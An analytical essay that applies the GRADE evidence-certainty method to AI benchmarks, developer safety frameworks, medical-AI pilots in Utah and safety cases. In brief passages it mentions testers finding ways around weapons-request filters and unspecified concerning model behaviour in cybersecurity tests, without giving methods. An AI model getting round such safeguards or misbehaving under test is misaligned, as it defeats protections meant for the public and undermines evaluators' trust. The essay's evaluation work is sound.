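Some disagreements are harder to explain. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on their benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 professional fields. Earlier that month, Epoch AI had found it well behind Fable 5.2 on work tasks. Both benchmarks are meant to represent valuable work. This may be another case of two models with different strengths, since the benchmarks cover different fields and Kan and colleagues also found Astra weak at software engineering. Until someone tests that explanation, a claim that either model is "better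 at work" should lose a level of certainty for inconsistency.

#### Indirectness and construct validity

The Epoch AI result is probably the clearest example of why a benchmark score can be indirect evidence about a job. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 nearly tied on Epoch's index, but on the work tasks in Hong's test, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. Anyone using the index to choose between them for this work would have thought the choice made no difference.

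The index still has some use. In the October round of the same test, the two models' predecessors had similar index scores and also tied on real work, at 65% each. The real-work test is also small, with 11 tasks in the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so a 50-point change on one task would move a model's average by 4.5 points. The test measures real work more directly than the index does but less precisely, and most evidence about AI at work involves a similar trade-off.

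Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 65% means a model's output met 65% of the items on a list of requirements, and the items it met may have been the easier ones. A human employee who submitted any of the outputs would have had to revise it, so "65% on real work" does not mean that the model can do 65% of the work.

Health benchmarks are also indirect because they underrepresent many of the people and problems that matter most. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 18,707 questions from six public benchmarks. Only 4.6% of the questions were about older adults, and 6.4% were about children. Another 5.5% were about managing a chronic disease, though chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of US doctor's office visits. Less than 0.7% were about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and most of those came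 from an online forum rather than conversations with a chatbot.

People may ask chatbots about different things than they take to a doctor, so the comparison with office visits is only a rough guide. The classification also treats a person as a standard adult unless the question suggests otherwise. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide almost no evidence about the missing questions, not that models do worse on them. This lack of evidence is enough for a GRADE user to lower the certainty of a claim about older patients, but not of a claim about the kinds of question that the benchmarks do contain.

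Construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, also fits under indirectness. A benchmark score is a kind of surrogate outcome, like bone density standing in for fractures in a drug trial. The less well it predicts the outcome people care about, the more it should lower the rating. Some benchmarks are also flawed regardless of what they predict. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI examined eight benchmarks, it verified one, found three flawed and could not reach a verdict on the other four. Reviewers could use such verdicts as a starting point, as they do with existing assessments of individual trials.

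### Two models and 500 tasks

In an invented example, one evaluator gives two models, acting as coding agents, the same 500 programming tasks, with the same software, budget and number of attempts, and records a result for every task. The tasks are new and private, so neither model can have trained on them. Model A solves 360 (72.0%) and model B solves 347 (69.4%).

| | B solved | B failed | Total |
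|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A solved | 320 | 40 | 360 |
| A failed | 27 | 113 | 140 |
| Total | 347 | 153 | 500 |

Only the 67 tasks that one model solved and the other failed can separate them:

- lead = (40 − 27) / 500 = 2.6 points
- standard error = √(40 + 27 − (40 − 27)² / 500) / 500 = 1.63 points
- 95% interval = 2.6 ± 1.96 × 1.63, or about −0.6 to 5.8 points

Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as results from separate sets of tasks, which would make the interval almost twice as wide, from about −3.0 to 8.2.

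A reviewer must decide what a claim means before rating it. If "A scores higher on this benchmark" refers only to this run, it needs no rating, since 360 is more than 347. Readers normally take it to mean more than that, for example that A would also score higher on another set of similar tasks. The interval applies to this broader claim because it treats the 500 tasks as a sample. It includes small leads for B, so the reviewer lowers the rating from high to moderate for imprecision.

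Suppose instead the claim is that A is better at fixing faults in a company's own software with code that its engineers will accept. The evidence is still imprecise, and it is also indirect, because the benchmark's automated tests do not check everything that an engineer would. The reviewer lowers the rating for indirectness by one more level if the company's software resembles the benchmark's, and by two more if it is very different.

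| Claim | Imprecision | Indirectness | Certainty | In plain words |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A scores higher on tasks like these | −1 | 0 | Moderate | A likely scores higher |
| A is better at the job | −1 | −1 | Low | A may be better |
| A is better at the job, in very different software | −1 | −2 | Very low | We are very uncertain whether A is better |

Running more tasks would reduce only the imprecision. With 2,000 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.0 to 4.2. The claim about the benchmark would rise to high certainty, but the claims about the job would rise only to moderate and low, and more tasks of the same kind could not raise them further.

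The company could instead try both agents on 60 faults from its own records and have engineers judge the results without knowing which agent wrote them. This would remove most of the indirectness. But if the agents disagreed as often as they did on the benchmark, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way. A company might reasonably use both the benchmark and its own trial, and a reviewer could then check whether the same agent did better in both.

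If the tasks were public and neither developer had disclosed whether it trained on them, the reviewer would also have to consider contamination. Memorising 10% of the tasks could add 4 points, as in the earlier example, and A's lead is only 2.6. It would seem fair to lower each rating by another level for risk of bias, leaving low certainty in the claim about the benchmark and very low certainty in both claims about the job.

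Oh's tests would be misleading in this example because they suit whole datasets better than single tasks. A wins 40 of the 500 tasks and ties on nearly all the rest, so its win rate is 8%. If B had solved none of the tasks that A failed, the evidence for A would be overwhelming, but A's win rate would still be 8% and it would fail the test.

### Experiment or observational study?

All these ratings start at high, as they would for a randomised trial. This is debatable, because the evaluator did not randomise anything.

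The argument for starting at high certainty is that random assignment is meant to make groups comparable, and giving both models the same tasks does this better. It is like a drug trial in which every patient takes both drugs and the first wears off completely before the second. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain A's lead, and a paired interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks. The evaluator also controls the prompts, tools and budget, as an experimenter would.

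On the other hand, the evaluator does not control how the models were built. Developers chose the training data, which may have included the benchmark's tasks, and may have tuned one model to the evaluator's software. These hidden differences resemble the ones that misled researchers about hormones and heart disease. On this view, a benchmark comparison is observational and should start at low certainty.

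Both arguments are right, but about different claims. The claim that A scores higher than B under given conditions is experimental, since only the model changed. The claim that A scores higher because of a new training method is usually observational, because A and B probably differ in many other ways. Comparing scores from two developers' launch pages is also closer to an observational study, since each developer chose its own settings. The routing review belongs in this group too. Many of its studies were experiments, but Mai and colleagues compared methods across papers with different baselines, so the cautious start in their methods section was the better choice.

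The evaluator's lack of control over training is still a problem for a same-task comparison, but it is better to treat it as a specific risk of bias. A reviewer then has to state whether the concern is contamination, tuning or something else, and can leave the rating unchanged when new, private tasks rule the concern out. Starting the rating at low and then lowering it again for contamination would count one problem twice. GRADE users who assess observational studies with ROBINS-I take the same approach of treating such problems as specific risks of bias.

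Starting every claim at low certainty would also make the scale less useful. Imprecision alone would then bring the claim that A scores higher on tasks like these down to very low, instead of moderate. A careful comparison on 500 private tasks would get the same rating as two numbers copied from rival companies' websites.

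## Separating evaluation evidence from decisions to release AI systems

If a reviewer concludes, with low certainty, that a new model may help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer must still decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. In medicine, a guideline panel would record that kind of decision as a separate recommendation, with its own strength and reasons. AI developers usually make the decision through a safety framework, where a single label can cover both the test results and the company's planned response.

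### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets "Capability Thresholds" for dangerous abilities. A model reaches one of them if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then protect the model under a stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It must also apply ASL-3 if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. A model can therefore be under ASL-3 because tests showed that it had reached the threshold, or because they did not show that it was far enough below it.

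Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic also wanted to practice running the safeguards before a model definitely needed them. The main safeguard was a set of filters that checked requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic said it might return to its baseline protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold for ASL-3.

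A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that "reached ASL-3" differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The confusion is understandable because people use "ASL-3" for both a fact about the model (whether Opus 4 can help someone make a weapon) and a choice by the company (how to protect it).

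OpenAI's framework has a similar label. A model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code, as High, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system met this definition. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives mixed results:

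| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No better than earlier OpenAI models, though all beat the average human score of 40% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Expert-level biology, 10 questions that need a literature search | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 |
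| Seven experts, who each used the system for 3 to 5 hours | It could greatly speed up people with laboratory experience, but some of its errors could cost a semi-experienced user months |

OpenAI reasoned that each recent improvement looked minor but that several together could put a model over the threshold. This is a sensible argument for caution, but it concerns the trend more than this system.

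A GRADE user would probably have low or very low certainty that ChatGPT agent met the definition of High. None of these tests measured whether novices could do the laboratory work, so the evidence is indirect. It is also imprecise because the 95% interval for 4 correct answers out of 10 runs from 17% to 69%. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that ran the ten-question test, chose questions that o3 usually gets wrong, which biases the comparison against o3. Other problems could have hidden some of the agent's ability. During two of SecureBio's other tests, the agent began answering after one short step of reasoning and scored below o3, apparently because its software had changed.

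### Strong precautions on weak evidence

Both companies took firm action on uncertain evidence. The closest of the situations in which GRADE allows this is one where an option has a modest known benefit and a possible catastrophic harm. Releasing Opus 4 without the new filters would have saved some computing power and kept some users' legitimate questions from being blocked, but it might also have helped someone start an epidemic. A panel could strongly recommend against that option on low-certainty evidence, because little would be lost if the filters later proved unnecessary. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

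However, this argument only supports releasing the model with safeguards over releasing it without them. Whether releasing it with safeguards is better than keeping it back depends on how well the safeguards work and how much good the model would do. Anthropic's own testing found a few potentially effective ways around its filters, which it says it found ways to fix. Developers who call a release "precautionary" should say what they are comparing it with, as GRADE panels do. Keeping a model back is a realistic alternative. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave only a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity.

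A precautionary label also becomes less informative with repeated use, because readers cannot tell from it whether the evidence has become stronger. OpenAI repeated its wording about ChatGPT agent almost exactly for GPT-5's reasoning model. In August 2026, it was "treating" its updated GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI could have avoided this by making three separate statements about ChatGPT agent, for example:

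- **Evidence:** The system may meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm (low certainty, because no test involved novices in a laboratory).
- **Safeguards:** We will not release it without the High safeguards (strong, because they cost little compared with the possible harm).
- **Release:** We will offer it to the public now instead of waiting (conditional, with reasons that cover its benefits and how well the safeguards resisted attack).

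The ratings here are illustrative, and OpenAI might defend different ones. Such statements would fit naturally in STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, because it already covers how results informed a developer's decisions.

### From results to release: Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic's system card from June 2026 covers two configurations of one model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its clearest example of how test results affected a release is in cybersecurity. On tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5, the version for general use, therefore has filters that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. With the filters on, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the filters only as "effective" at detecting such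 requests. That claim needs a certainty rating at least as much as the test scores do, because the case for releasing Fable 5 widely depends on it, and a filter that catches every request in a standard test could still miss some from a determined attacker.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not cross its threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This admission is useful, but it states certainty only relative to earlier models, so readers cannot tell whether the judgement was still fairly clear or close to a guess.

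The rating for alignment risk, the danger that the model itself behaves in harmful ways its developer did not intend, is harder to interpret. The card's summary originally rated this risk "low", but on June 25 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" to match the detailed section. In the card for the next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

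So the same word describes both how large the risk is and how sure Anthropic is about it. There is a reasonable argument for combining them, because uncertainty about a very small risk can make the expected risk larger. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 900, more than ten times the more likely figure. A company should use the average when deciding whether to release a model, but its report should still give both estimates and its confidence in each. Further research could lower the average if the 1 in 100 estimate is wrong, whereas a known risk of 1 in 900 would call for changes to the model or its safeguards.

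Developers could separate evaluation evidence from release decisions without creating a new kind of document. The card for Mythos Preview already has one section on how Anthropic made the release decision and another on the evaluations.

### Supervision that loosens in stages

Utah has a policy similar to GRADE's recommendation to use a treatment only in research. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant regulator can agree to relax a rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an agreement is only a decision that a specific use is worth studying under supervision, not an endorsement of the product.

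In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two doctors approve each prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A doctor checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
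| 3 | Later patients | None given | A doctor checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription.

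These targets are weaker evidence than they may appear. If the doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% if none of 500 does. Such rates would be alarming for a drug with dangerous side effects, but Nolla's AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments and must not treat patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected, so the state has other grounds for expecting serious harm to be rare. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser as saying that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

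Agreement with doctors is also a surrogate outcome, since patients want clearer skin. Doctors also disagree with each other, so 95% is hard to interpret alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore expects companies, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, to publish both how often reviewers disagree with the AI and a measured rate of how often humans disagree with each other. But because the pilot has no comparison group, it can't show whether Nolla's patients do better or worse than they would have done with a dermatologist.

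Utah has changed its conditions as it has learned more. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions overall. Now it must complete 250 for each group of medicines. This reduces indirectness, because a good record on blood-pressure drugs is weak evidence about performance on antidepressants. The targets also differ between pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests to Legion Health, and over 99% on the next 1,000. Legion's AI renews prescriptions and must refer patients with signs of suicidal thoughts or mania to a clinician. Its mistakes could therefore do more harm than a poor choice of acne cream.

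Anthropic's plan for Opus 4 was less definite. The company would consider removing the extra safeguards if it judged that the model was below the threshold, but it had no numerical target like Utah's.

### Whose values, and who decides?

A guideline panel usually advises on treatments whose benefits and harms both fall on the patient. When a developer releases a powerful model, its users get most of the benefit, but an attack that uses the model could harm people who have never used it. There is no agreed list of outcomes to consider in a release decision, and no agreed way to weigh users' interests against those of potential victims.

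This makes the decision harder, but developers should still state the values behind it. They already choose which outcomes to consider when they set thresholds for weapons but not, for example, for lost jobs. The panels that preferred different drugs to prevent strokes and treat diseased leg arteries also disagreed about values, and their readers could see how. GRADE's weak, or "conditional", recommendations let patients decline a treatment, but this does not carry over to the release of a model, which bystanders cannot decline. For harms to third parties, a "conditional" decision should therefore mean a limited or reversible release instead of leaving the choice to each user.

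General-purpose models also have many uses, so a developer cannot begin with one specific question as GRADE users do. Utah avoids this problem by approving one product from one company for a defined set of tasks. A developer can still make separate decisions for different types of users and requests, as Anthropic did by passing Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to an older model. This works less well if the developer publishes the model's weights, because others can then remove the safeguards and use the model for anything.

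Perhaps the most difficult problem is that the developer usually both judges the evidence and makes the release decision. Outsiders did some of the testing on ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI drew the conclusions and decided whether to launch. Guideline panels commonly require members to declare their financial interests, and may bar those with a direct stake from chairing the panel or voting on the recommendation. A developer can't exclude everyone with a stake in its product, but it could ask outsiders to rate the certainty of the evidence before its executives decide, and publish those ratings even if the executives disagree. This wouldn't prevent a bad decision, but it would make it harder for the executives to adjust the evidence to justify one.

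In Utah, a company can propose its own safety targets, but the state and the relevant regulator must approve them. A government can still leave out people who should be involved. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state with concerns about the Doctronic pilot, including how late the board had learned of the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss new proposals.

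### Safety cases as an alternative

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to justify the use of dangerous systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, evidence and arguments. For example, a claim might be that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the evidence might be that it failed at a set of test attacks. The argument explains why that failure supports the claim, including why real attackers could not get the model to do more than the testers did.

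A safety case may suit a release decision better than GRADE does. GRADE users normally rate an estimate of an effect, whereas a developer may have to combine capability tests, security audits, monitoring and expert opinion. In a safety case, the developer must show how this evidence together supports the claim that the system is safe to release, so a critic can look for the weakest step in the argument.

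But the method works best for systems whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a supplier may update the model without telling the company that built a product on it. AI safety cases also often rely on comparisons such as "no worse than the current system", even when nobody has formally certified the current system. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for such arguments, and software that updates a case as new test results arrive. Government bodies or accredited third parties would check the case before approving the system.

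These changes would not separate evidence from decisions. Calling a system "acceptably safe" already involves a judgement about how much risk is worth taking, and a developer who starts from that conclusion has an incentive to look for evidence that supports it. Safety cases also deal mainly with risk, so they give little help in weighing it against the benefits of release. A developer could use a safety case to set out its evidence on each danger, have outsiders rate the certainty of the main claims, and then use a separate table to make the release decision.

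### An illustrative decision table

In this invented example, a developer must decide whether to release a new model to everyone or, for the first six months, only to organisations it has vetted. The new model is better than the developer's current one at writing software and planning experiments. Under either option, filters would block dangerous biology requests. Before testing, the developer decided that it would be seriously concerned if the unfiltered model raised novices' success rate on a harmless stand-in for weapons work by 10 percentage points or more.

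| Consideration | Evidence | Judgement | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | Programmers finished 12% more tasks than with the current model | Moderate benefit | Moderate, because the tasks were simpler than real work |
| Help for novices without filters | 30 of 120 succeeded with the model, and 24 of 120 with only the internet, a difference of 5 points (−6 to 16) | May be below the level of concern | Low, because of imprecision and the stand-in task |
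| Strength of the filters | Outside testers found two ways around them in 500 hours, and the developer fixed both | May stop most misuse | Low, because attackers may have more time |
| Legitimate questions blocked | 40 of 10,000 biology questions | Small harm | High |
| Public values | In a survey, most people accepted a six-month delay to reduce a small risk of mass deaths | Favours caution | Moderate, because the question was hypothetical |
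| Equity | Small laboratories are less likely to pass vetting | Favours general release | Not rated |
| Feasibility | The developer has enough staff to vet 300 organisations | Limited release is possible | Not rated |

Three outsiders rated the evidence. The developer's executives decided strongly against releasing the model without filters, and conditionally in favour of releasing it to vetted organisations first.

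The developer will consider general release after six months, or sooner if a larger trial rules out a 10-point increase and testers find no new way around the filters.

The developer can use the review condition to decide what research to fund. If the success rates stayed at 25% and 20%, a trial with about 540 people in each group would bring the top of the interval just below 10 percentage points. The certainty would rise only from low to moderate, because a larger trial would not make the stand-in task any more like real weapons work.

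Another company could accept every rating in the table and still release the model to everyone at once, because it cared more about small laboratories or thought six months of faster research was worth the risk. Its critics would have to argue with it about those values, since a better benchmark could not settle the disagreement.
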